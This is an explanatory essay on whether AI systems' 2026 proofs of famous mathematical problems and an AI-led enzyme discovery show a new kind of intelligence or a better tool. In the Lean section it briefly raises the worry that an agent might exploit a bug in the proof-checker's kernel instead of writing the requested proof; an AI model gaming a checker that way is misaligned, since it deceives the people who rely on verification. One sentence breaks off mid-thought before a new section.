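# Do AI's mathematical proofs and biological discoveries show a new kind of intelligence or a better tool?

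## The recent results and the two ways of reading them

Since May 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) systems have settled some of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur. AI also found previously undescribed biological systems.

Observers draw opposite conclusions from these results, and the difference matters to anyone who has to forecast or regulate AI. On the tool reading, the results come from powerful instruments that people applied to questions people had posed, so they are weak evidence of ability elsewhere. On the intelligence reading, they come from a general ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which will show up in other fields too. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) presents both readings. The AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky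 called the Riemann hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as an early warning of dangerous AI. But Williams writes that we might equally live in a world where models solve the toughest problems in mathematics and struggle to plan a wedding.

### How the systems work

Most of these results come from general-purpose models, which developers train on broad data and people can use for many tasks. AlphaFold, by contrast, is excellent at predicting the shapes of proteins, the task it was built for, but can't do other tasks.

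A large language model is a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values. Developers collect an enormous amount of text, break it into words or parts of words, and adjust the values until the function gives a high probability to the piece that comes next. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, describe the result as an imperfect representation of language that still holds a surprising amount of information about its patterns. Tens of thousands of paid workers then rate the model's outputs, and developers use the ratings to steer it towards answers that people prefer.

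A further stage, reinforcement learning with a verifier, matters more for mathematics. A verifier is anything that checks whether an attempt succeeded, such as a proof checker or a laboratory test. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and the verifier marks each one as a success or a failure. The training program then adjusts the model's values to make the steps in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less so, and repeats the process with another problem. Nobody has to read the attempts, so training can continue for as long as there are problems and computing power. It works best where checking is easy and reliable, as in mathematics and programming, but there is no such checker for a wedding plan. This is one reason to expect uneven abilities, though habits that help with proofs, such as splitting a problem into cases or going back after an error, could also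 be useful in other work.

A verifier can also help after training, while the model works. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't*, built a system in which a language model proposes proof strategies and a proof checker accepts or rejects each step. If the checker is reliable, a wrong idea wastes only computing time. The system solved nine open problems of the kind associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős.

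That system is an agent, a model run in a loop so that it can plan, use software and act over many steps. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, contrasts agents with assistants, which respond to one request after another. Agents split a large objective into smaller ones and may pass these to other agents. He treats the two as points on a continuum of autonomy. Autonomy here means how much of the work, from choosing the question to checking the answer, was done without a person.

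### What a formal proof certifies

Mathematicians normally write proofs in prose and skip steps that a trained reader can fill in, whereas a formal proof includes every step. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives David Hilbert's definition from about a century ago: a proof is a sequence of statements A₁, …, Aₙ in which every Aᵢ either is an axiom or follows from two earlier entries, some Aⱼ and the statement "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ". If the list already contains "n is divisible by 4" and "if n is divisible by 4, then n is even", the next line may read "n is even". Checking such a list takes patience but no insight. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) notes that people generally leave the checking to a computer because there are so many steps.

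Lean is a programming language for writing proofs of this kind, and Mathlib is its shared library of definitions and theorems. Every proof has to pass a check by Lean's kernel, a small program at its core. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that trusting a single program is risky, so Lean's developers recommend exporting a proof and running several independently written checkers on it. This became more pressing in 2026 because AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and some people wondered whether an agent might exploit a bug in the kernel instead of writing the requested proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this without explicit instructions.

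Valid steps are only part of what a reader needs. The code must also prove the theorem that the accompanying paper announces. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), an essay on a blog about Lean, sets out four tests, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Riemann proof, 17 million lines of Lean, passed them all:

1. The statement is right. Experts had already vetted the version in Mathlib.
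2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem at the end of the code with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted the export, including two that come with their own proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

The third test can fail. In October OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released hundreds of mathematics papers, some with Lean code. According to a passage of the Xena essay that theHigherGeometer (2026) posted on Mastodon, 290 theorems came with code, and in around 38 of those cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that the code did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code matches a corollary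 in the paper.

The truth of the Riemann hypothesis, then, is no longer in dispute. But Lean's check doesn't show how the proof was found or whether anyone understands it. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, notes that the release came without a human-readable version. An attempt to produce one had run past 250,000 pages.

### The results since May 2026

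Models were already doing some research-level mathematics before the larger results. *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, in Quanta Magazine, reports that they solved more than half of the ten questions in a February challenge called First Proof. Mathematicians had picked the questions because the answers were unlikely to be in the training data.

- 20 May: OpenAI announces that a language model has resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Williams calls it the first somewhat famous problem to fall to such a model.
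- 10 August: Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that an unreleased version of the company's model Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but made progress on a related problem. The hypothesis concerns the points where a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero, and Claude improved a longstanding lower bound on the fraction of those points that obey it.
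- 7 September: Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announce AI-assisted results on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction.
- 8 September: OpenAI announces that its agents have solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns fluids with friction and carries a $1 million prize.
- 6 October: OpenAI releases 722 papers, each the product of about three hours of model work on average, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Williams counts 706 significant results. OpenAI later retracts three papers over a sign error.
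- 20 November: Alpöge, working with Claude, releases a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The same day he and Buckmaster announce a stronger Navier-Stokes result.
- 21 November: The Lean and Mathlib communities certify the Riemann proof.

### Is it intelligence, and is it a new kind?

Whether AI is "a new kind of intelligence" depends on whether it is intelligent at all and, if so, whether its intelligence is unlike the human kind. Someone could argue that the models are intelligent but not in a new way, because they learned human reasoning from human text. Someone else could accept that the models work nothing like a brain and still deny that they are intelligent, as everyone does with a pocket calculator.

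Whether an AI system is intelligent depends partly on how broad its ability is and how far it reaches past what the system already had. The pattern of its mistakes helps show whether its ability differs in kind from ours. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) describes models that could beat experts on a complex problem and also assert that all odd numbers are prime, an error that mathematicians stop making early in training. Johannes Schmitt, a mathematician in Zurich, made a similar point to Quanta Magazine, saying that virtually nobody with mathematical training would make so many basic errors while also producing subtle, original and correct ideas. Very high ability at some tasks, combined with weakness at others that people find easy, is decent evidence of a difference in kind, but it does not settle whether to call the models intelligent.

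### Five definitions and one proof

Much of the quarrel over the word "intelligence" comes from people using different definitions. Applying those definitions to a single achievement shows how much the choice matters. The Navier-Stokes proof is a good candidate because so much about its making is public. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how it was produced. About 10,000 agents, running on an unreleased model under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, worked for 88 hours and exchanged almost five million messages. Another model then took 17 hours to write the result in Lean. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars. The proof relied heavily on a strategy by two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had come close but lacked one step.

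The most abstract definition is from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They took ten definitions by psychologists and boiled them down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. ("Agent" here means anything that acts, a person included.) An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards: a game, a puzzle, a job. Their measure is

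$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent and E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight, so one that takes 20 bits to describe has a weight of about a millionth.

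As a result, brilliance at a single complicated task adds almost nothing to the score. Legg and Hutter's own example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which scores below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards, because the crude program has some success in a great many simple environments. Even on the very generous assumption that 300 bits sufficed to describe the Navier-Stokes problem together with a checker, the proof could add at most 2⁻³⁰⁰ to the score, a number with ninety zeros after the decimal point. To raise its score noticeably, the same model would have to perform well on other tasks.

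The formula also places no restriction on how the agent picks its actions, so 10,000 agents sending five million messages score the same as one person with a pencil who gets the same results. This seems inconsistent with a remark elsewhere in the same paper that trying a vast number of possible solutions might eventually work without requiring much intelligence. Nobody can compute K exactly, so no one will ever be able to calculate a real system's score. The verdict on Deep Blue depends on the weighting, which Legg and Hutter justify by Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on decisions across many environments but rejects that justification.

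Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, thinks the single absolute scale is a mistake. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the new tasks differ from the old. Skill is only the output of intelligence, and with unlimited built-in knowledge or practice, developers can raise a system's performance on a task as high as they like while it may still be unable to generalise. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice on tasks that neither could have known in advance, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill.

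The Navier-Stokes proof clearly shows skill, but to judge the model's efficiency by this standard, one would need to know how much relevant mathematics it had absorbed, how much the Madrid strategy helped, and how hard the missing step was. The parties also disagree about what contributed to the proof. Buckmaster appears to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents may have benefited from work he and Alpöge did using OpenAI's models.

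There is a further complication, which I find in Chollet's own formalism and

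## What the individual mathematical breakthroughs show

The mathematical results of 2026 are like medical case reports. A report of an unheard-of recovery shows that such a recovery can happen, and its details may hint at why, but it doesn't show how many similar patients died. How far each result favours the tool reading or the intelligence reading depends on who chose the problem, who chose the approach, whether the ideas were already published, how much computing it took, and whether people understand the answer.

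### The unit distance conjecture

The case from May is the best documented. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) rewrote OpenAI's proof in a few pages, and each of the nine mathematicians added a verdict on it.

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives nearly 2n, but Erdős found a way to get more pairs from a grid. Two grid points that differ by a steps across and b steps up are √(a² + b²) apart, and some numbers are a sum of two squares in several ways. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Counting signs and order, 16 different moves have length √65, so every point far enough from the edge has 16 others at that distance. Shrinking the grid so that √65 becomes 1 gives nearly 8n unit distances.

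The number 65 works well because it is 5 × 13, and both primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Each further prime of that kind doubles the number of moves (5 × 13 × 17 = 1,105 gives 32). But the primes get larger, so the moves get longer, and they still have to fit inside the grid. Erdős's total comes to about

$$n^{\,1 + c/\log\log n}$$

pairs for some constant c. Since log log n grows without limit, though extremely slowly, the exponent sinks back towards 1. Erdős conjectured that every arrangement suffers the same fate, and most experts believed him. The best limit anyone had proved was an exponent of 4/3, in 1984.

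OpenAI's model showed that the exponent can stay above 1 by a fixed amount, however large n gets. To see how, we can treat the grid point (a, b) as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. In this number system, called the Gaussian integers, the prime 5 splits into two mirror-image factors, 2 + i and 2 − i. Dividing the first by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has length exactly 1, so adding it to any point moves that point by one unit. An arrangement with many unit distances therefore needs a number system with many numbers of length 1, and a set of points where adding one of those numbers to a point often gives another point in the set.

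The Gaussian integers belong to a number field, the system you get by adding i to the ordinary fractions and doing arithmetic with it. Its degree is 2, because it takes two fractions to specify an element. The model moved to fields of higher and higher degree. In the simplified version by Alon and colleagues, the argument runs as follows:

1. Take fields of degree 2f, with f growing without limit, in which one fixed prime, say 101, splits into f mirror-image pairs of factors. A construction that Golod and Shafarevich published in the 1960s supplies them.
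2. In each pair, divide k copies between the factor and its mirror image. There are k + 1 ways to do this, and so (k + 1)ᶠ combinations over all the pairs.
3. These combinations are not yet numbers but more abstract objects called ideals. Ideals fall into a finite number h of classes, and dividing one by another from the same class gives something that corresponds to a genuine number. Dividing that number by its own mirror image gives a number of length 1. Some class must hold at least (k + 1)ᶠ/h of the combinations, which yields at least that many numbers of length 1.
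4. In these fields h is at most a fixed number raised to the power f, so a large enough k outweighs it.
5. There are f ways to place such a field in the complex plane (not counting mirror images), and a number with length 1 in one placement has length 1 in all of them. Collect the elements, with a fixed denominator, that lie within a fixed distance of a centre in every placement. Then draw one placement on the sheet.

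Adding a number of length 1 to an element that is not too near the edge gives another element of the collection. When f is large most elements do lie near the edge, but this loss is also only a fixed number to the power f, and k outweighs it too. The drawing ends up with at most Aᶠ points and at least half of Bᶠ unit distances, where neither A nor B depends on f, and B is larger than A. So n points have at least

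$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, n^{\,\log B/\log A}$$

unit distances, and that exponent stays the same, above 1, as f grows. It is only just above 1. With the sample values that Alon and colleagues use, it is 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸, and n would need about 5 × 10³⁶ digits before the excess made a factor of two. The conjecture was about what happens eventually, though, so any fixed excess refutes it. Arul Shankar, one of the nine, points out the change of perspective: Erdős kept one field and brought in more primes, while the model kept the primes and varied the field.

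Someone gave the model the problem, but the model produced the approach itself. According to a footnote in the *Remarks*, it generated the mathematics "in one shot", and people then improved the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This means that nobody steered the argument, but it leaves open how many other runs, or attempts at other problems, had failed.

Most of the proof's ingredients had already been published. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had sorted ideals into classes for a different purpose. Other mathematicians had used the Golod–Shafarevich fields to build error-correcting codes, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had published a stronger version of the fields than the proof needs. The model's paper does not properly credit this earlier work. Melanie Matchett Wood notes that if a human had written the paper, one would infer that they hadn't known of the work, but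 a model is in some sense familiar with the whole literature.

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, thinks nobody had put the published pieces together because four unlikely things had to coincide. A good mathematician had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős kept saying was true, believe that other number fields were worth the effort, and know enough class field theory (the branch of number theory behind the towers of fields) to complete the disproof. Will Sawin explains why the third was so unlikely. The natural way to generalise the grid is to fix some other field and take more and more of its points, but every field gives exactly Erdős's bound. Someone exploring in that direction would see no hint that the field mattered, and so no reason to try a whole sequence of them. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample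 with fields of bounded degree. He thought of increasing the degree, but found the prospect "very scary" and made no progress.

Bloom concludes that the model had superhuman patience and was familiar with a vast array of techniques, which fits the view that AI is a better tool. But Shankar, who read a record of the model's reasoning, thinks current models can have "original ingenious ideas". The model spent most of that record looking for a counterexample. It ran quickly through a wide range of ideas, then worked methodically once it found the crucial one. Daniel Litt calls this the first autonomous AI result that excites him for its own sake. He compares it to a few well-known problems that were solved by a short, clever argument, such as the sensitivity conjecture, and suspects that many more such problems will soon turn up.

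Wood's verdict is the most deflationary. She says the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent a similar amount of time looking for one a month earlier. This may well be true, but it assumes that someone had already told them to look for a counterexample and had assigned number theorists to a geometry problem. Those two decisions are half of Bloom's list, and Wood herself says nobody had any particular reason to make them.

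Timothy Gowers would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, without hesitation. Yet he was relieved to learn that it was a disproof. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying lots of things and getting lucky, but thought a proof would have needed a major new idea. He guesses that the disproof was fairly easy, using a rough measure of difficulty based on how much hinting an expert would need. Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University was even less impressed by an AI-found counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomials. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, he thought it mostly showed that there are "a lot of polynomials".

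Mathematicians understand the unit distance proof and have used it. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that they substantially improved the result within weeks, and that four of them, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products.

### The Navier–Stokes problem

In this case the approach came from two mathematicians in Madrid, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The prize problem asks whether a smoothly moving fluid can develop an infinite spike in a finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up. OpenAI's agents proved that it can. In a post of 8 September, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) describes the pair's strategy. It builds a flow in stages, each adding a small, localised ripple of higher frequency than the last. The slower motion amplifies the ripple exponentially, so that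 the ripple takes over just in time for the next stage, but the ripple hardly disturbs the slower motion. For similar equations, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had made this work only with an external force that was not smooth.

Buckmaster and Alpöge, with a good deal of AI input, got the strategy to work for the Euler equations with a smooth force and announced this a day before OpenAI's result. Tao writes that outside events made them release it far earlier than they had planned. A dispute over credit followed. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) describe a debate about what people and machines had each contributed, and quote Buckmaster's statement that "This is a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment." That comparison can support either answer, since Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could only play chess.

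The dispute affects what the case is evidence of. If OpenAI's agents found the missing step unaided, they did something the two people closest to the problem had not managed. If they benefited from Alpöge and Buckmaster's work, the step was partly human. Either way, two groups using AI made the same strategy work with smooth forces within days of each other, so the remaining gap can't have been very wide by then. The agents' result is still good evidence that thousands of copies of a model can carry out a long, technical plan, but weaker evidence that a model can come up with one.

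It is also less clear what people have learned from it. Five days before the announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mainly AI-generated solution might spoil the problem as a source of further advances. He also noted that the question has little practical importance, because engineers and forecasters already know how well their fluid simulations work. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen then compared OpenAI's written proof with its Lean proof and found that the two do not correspond. The theorem is not in doubt, but people who study the written proof are not studying the argument that Lean checked.

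Alpöge and Buckmaster's stronger result of 20 November needs no external force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, says the strategy is broadly clear. Alpöge and Buckmaster computed an approximate flow that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, and proved that an exact solution lies close to it. This was one of the routes experts had expected to work.

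### OpenAI's October release

The October release contains hundreds of papers, so it looks more like a survey than a case report. Quanta, cited by Torres, counts 377 results rather than 706. Most of them came from a single prompt, and each paper took only hours of model work, so neither heavy human steering nor an exceptional amount of computing can explain them.

This makes the release better evidence of autonomy than the Navier–Stokes proof. Luck is also a poor explanation for several hundred results. But OpenAI published the successes without the number of problems the model tried, so the model could have solved most of them or one in fifty.

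Mathematicians have built on at least one of the results, an argument that rules out Siegel zeros, which are hypothetical exceptions to the expected behaviour of functions related to the zeta function. Tao (2026), in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, used the activity around these zeros to start a public experiment in using AI to deepen human understanding rather than replace it. Alpöge recognised the argument as related to a method by the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov, and his proof of the Riemann hypothesis derives from the same method. By November, mathematicians could draw on published ideas that a model had produced a few weeks earlier.

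### The Riemann hypothesis

Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the hypothesis as the claim that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. If this is true, the count of primes up to any size strays as little as possible from its expected value. Everyone in the field knew the problem, but Howlett (2026), in *Why no one is trying to solve math’s greatest mystery*, reported in May that hardly anyone was working on it. The 167 years since Riemann posed it therefore suggest more recent effort than there was.

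In August, Claude produced a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that an Anthropic employee with little mathematical training told the model to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left it to work for about a day and a half. Anthropic reported that the model raised the lower bound from 41.6% to 67.2% of the zeros along the way. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) that the model was doing interesting research, "as opposed to just solving specific problems that are fed into it." He is partly right, since nobody had asked for the improved bound, but improving it was a longstanding human goal, so the model moved from one known question to another. The proof combined several existing frameworks, yet James Maynard of Oxford told Scientific American that the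 problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the result seemed to provide one. The two descriptions are compatible, because mathematicians often call a new combination of known methods a new idea.

The full proof in November came about differently. Torres, citing Quanta, describes months of repeated, expert-guided work. Alpöge says that he steered Claude towards an analogy with a simpler setting, after which Claude far outpaced him, partly in areas where he has little expertise. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) considers Alpöge perhaps the best of anyone at getting new theorems out of AI. Persiflage doesn't say how much of this is skill and how much is access to better models and more computing, only that it is "surely some of both". Expert guidance may not explain the difference between August and November, because the model may have improved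 in between and the November work took months rather than a day and a half.

The proof draws heavily on existing mathematics. Tao's first impression was that it uses the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program (a web of conjectures and theorems linking number theory to other fields). The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The code gives a rough idea of how much of the proof is new. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that the final argument needs only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools, including many well-established theories that nobody had put into Lean. Most of the 17 million lines are therefore a translation of known mathematics, which is an enormous job but a separate one from discovering the proof.

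Most of the 17 million lines also turned out to be unnecessary. Volunteers who deleted everything that the final theorem didn't use could remove only about 8%. But on 25 November, five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a complete rewrite in about 76,000 lines, with a more readable edition of 300,000. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked that the short edition proves exactly the same theorems. Alpöge had mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he later called this a "joke", having lengthened the document on purpose. The real figure is about 60,000 pages, and he expects that most of those are unnecessary too. The original length is therefore weak evidence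 that only a machine could follow such an argument.

Still, nobody can yet explain the proof from start to finish. Rubinstein's guide to the case of the zeta function, written with the help of three companies' models, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but does not fully prove any of them. For now, the complaint that AI proofs are unintelligible is fair in this case, but the proof shrank by more than 99% in five days, so it may become intelligible soon.

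### A barrier and a five-page counterexample

Three days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, with Lean versions, as Scott Aaronson (2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The statement compares the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. If the table has rows a, b and c, d, its determinant is ad − bc and its permanent is ad + bc. For a table with ten rows, each is a sum of more than 3.6 million products. The determinant has a shortcut that takes roughly n³ steps for n rows. VP ≠ VNP means that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, and that the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of n. The question had been open since the late 1970s, and Lance Fortnow (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, called the answer the year's most important result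 in computational complexity so far.

Proving this theorem requires ruling out every possible recipe, including those nobody has thought of, whereas a counterexample requires only one object. In May, Gowers was relieved that the model had only found a counterexample. That reason for relief no longer held within six months, because AI had produced proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and then of VP ≠ VNP. Two companies had proofs, which also makes a fluke less likely, provided they worked independently.

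Anthropic settled the invariant subspace problem on 2 December, again with a counterexample. When a ball rotates, its axis stays where it was. More generally, any linear transformation of a complex space with finitely many dimensions, two or more, sends some line through the origin into itself. The problem is whether every well-behaved (bounded) linear transformation of an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the kind of space that physicists use in quantum mechanics, sends some closed subspace into itself, other than zero and the whole space. The answer is no. Mathematicians already had counterexamples in some other infinite-dimensional spaces, but not in this one. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the argument, that Anthropic's researchers confirmed it and that a formal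 version passed computer checks. The five-page paper is signed by Claude.

The contrast between five pages and 17 million lines rules out one version of the tool reading, in which AI succeeds only by handling more detail than a person could. But it doesn't show how hard the argument was to find, because a model could produce the same five pages directly or after a million failed attempts.

### The cases side by side

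| Result | Who chose the problem | Who chose the approach | Were the ideas in print? | Computing | Do people understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance (May) | Erdős, 1946 | The model | Most ingredients, but not the combination | One run, size unclear | Yes, in a few pages |
| Navier–Stokes (September) | A standing prize problem | Mainly Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa | The strategy was; the origin of the last step is in dispute | About 10,000 agents for 88 hours | The strategy, yes; the written and Lean proofs differ |
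| October release | Presumably OpenAI, from open questions | Mostly the model, from one prompt | Varies | About three hours per paper | Varies |
| Riemann (November) | Riemann, 1859 | Alpöge at first, then largely Claude | Much of the toolkit | Months of work, size unclear | Not yet |
| VP ≠ VNP (November) | An open problem since the late 1970s | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Invariant subspace (December) | An open problem for decades | Apparently the model | Unclear | Unclear | Short enough to read in full |

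The column on who chose the problem is the most uniform. In every case, people had posed the question, stated it precisely and decided that it mattered. This is what we would expect if AI is a tool, though mathematicians also spend much of their careers on other people's questions and are not considered tools. The approaches are far more mixed. The invariant subspace paper is an exception to an earlier pattern, in which the most famous results seemed to need the most human guidance.

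Smithsonian Magazine's report on the Jacobian conjecture also relayed the view that models couldn't yet provide reliable step-by-step proofs of conjectures. The Riemann proof refuted that view, because one success is enough to disprove a claim that something can't happen, however many other attempts fail.

None of the six rows shows how often models succeed because, as Wood warned about the unit distance result, a published success doesn't show all the times a model claimed a proof and was wrong. If companies try their models on thousands of problems and announce only the ones the models solve, the list of successes will look impressive at almost any success rate. Yudkowsky partly answers this concern for one row by pointing out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance. In remarks quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he grants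 that one could reasonably ask of the earlier results whether AI was picking off famous problems that happened to be easy for it. His point answers the charge that someone chose the target after seeing the result, but it doesn't show how often a model would succeed on the next problem of that difficulty, or on an ordinary one.

The six mathematical cases in the table also cannot settle how general the ability is. They cover geometry, fluids, number theory, complexity and infinite-dimensional spaces, which is too wide a range for a trick that works in only one area of mathematics. But every question in the table has an exact statement and an answer that a program can check, so the cases provide almost no evidence about work that has neither.

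The breakthroughs give the least evidence about how the model reached its proofs, which is what the two readings mostly disagree about. Bloom and Shankar looked at the same proof, and one was impressed by its patience and the other by its ingenuity. Even the record of the model's reasoning may not decide between the two readings, since Gowers points out that a lot of additional thought could lie behind each step it shows.

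## What the discoveries in biology show

Problems in biology seldom have the exact statements and checkable answers that those mathematical problems had. AlphaFold, the best-known AI success in biology, addressed one that did. It is a useful baseline because few people took it for a general intelligence.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold, built by Google DeepMind, predicts this shape from the order of the amino acids. It learned from more than 100,000 shapes that biologists had determined by experiment, and it also compares a protein with its relatives in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together from species to species, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to make up for a change in the other. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared a Nobel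 Prize, but few people took its success as evidence that it could plan an experiment.

A great scientific result is not enough to show that AI is a new kind of intelligence. Unlike AlphaFold, a general-purpose model can be given a loosely worded goal and left to choose the steps. One of those steps may be to run a specialist program such as AlphaFold, which makes it harder to say what deserves credit for the result. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* that in February Anthropic was arguing that agents might matter more for unglamorous work than for big breakthroughs. By September, the company was announcing a discovery.

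### A search for unusual enzymes

The discovery concerns reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, the opposite of the usual direction. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain why they thought a language model might find new ones. Ordinary software looks for relatives of a known enzyme and sorts them by features chosen in advance, so it misses unusual features that nobody thought to include. An expert reading the DNA might notice them, but the databases hold billions of sequences, too many for experts to read.

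CRISPR is the obvious precedent. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), biologists first noticed it as an unusual repeated sequence in the DNA of certain bacteria. Between the repeats are pieces of viral DNA. The bacterium copies these into short RNAs, which guide a cutting enzyme to any virus with a matching sequence. Researchers later adapted this mechanism to edit genes.

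Anthropic's scientists began by prompting Claude to look for interesting new reverse transcriptases in a large body of DNA data, according to 张's *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (2026). The search then ran without the scientists for 21.5 hours, in 949 agent sessions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). It covered 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that the agents gathered about 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picked out 3,500 candidate systems, and wrote reports on 20 of them for people to read.

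One agent examined the raw DNA beside an odd reverse transcriptase from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. It called the sequence "spectacular" because it could see a row of repeats "by eye". It then compared the enzyme with known families, counted the repeats, searched the literature and passed the find to people for review. Anthropic named the family array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART. Each system has a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene and a long array of repeats of about 200 DNA letters each.

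Yoon and colleagues also examined the internal computations of the model, Claude Mythos 5. A language model computes long lists of numbers as it processes text, and researchers can often find patterns in them that grow strong for one kind of input. Yoon and colleagues attribute the agent's behaviour to particular patterns that respond to repeated DNA. This supports their account that the agent recognised the repeats directly from the sequence, without a repeat-finding program. But such programs have existed for decades, and genomes contain many repeats, so the same patterns presumably respond to many uninteresting stretches of DNA. It was harder to judge that this array, next to this enzyme, was worth reporting, and patterns that respond to repeated DNA can't explain that judgement.

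Human scientists did all the laboratory work. They found that when a phage infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, the array produces large amounts of short, separate RNAs. Yoon and colleagues think these RNAs may direct the enzyme, as guide RNAs do in CRISPR. But they have not shown that the enzyme is active, nobody knows what the system does for the phage, and there is no experimental evidence that it can edit genes.

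Accounts of how much people contributed differ slightly. Anthropic said its scientists' involvement was limited to the first prompt and the laboratory work. But the company's technical report, as Bot Mutiny notes, describes a second phase in which the scientists directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, credited the find "mostly, though not entirely," to Claude, which seems more accurate.

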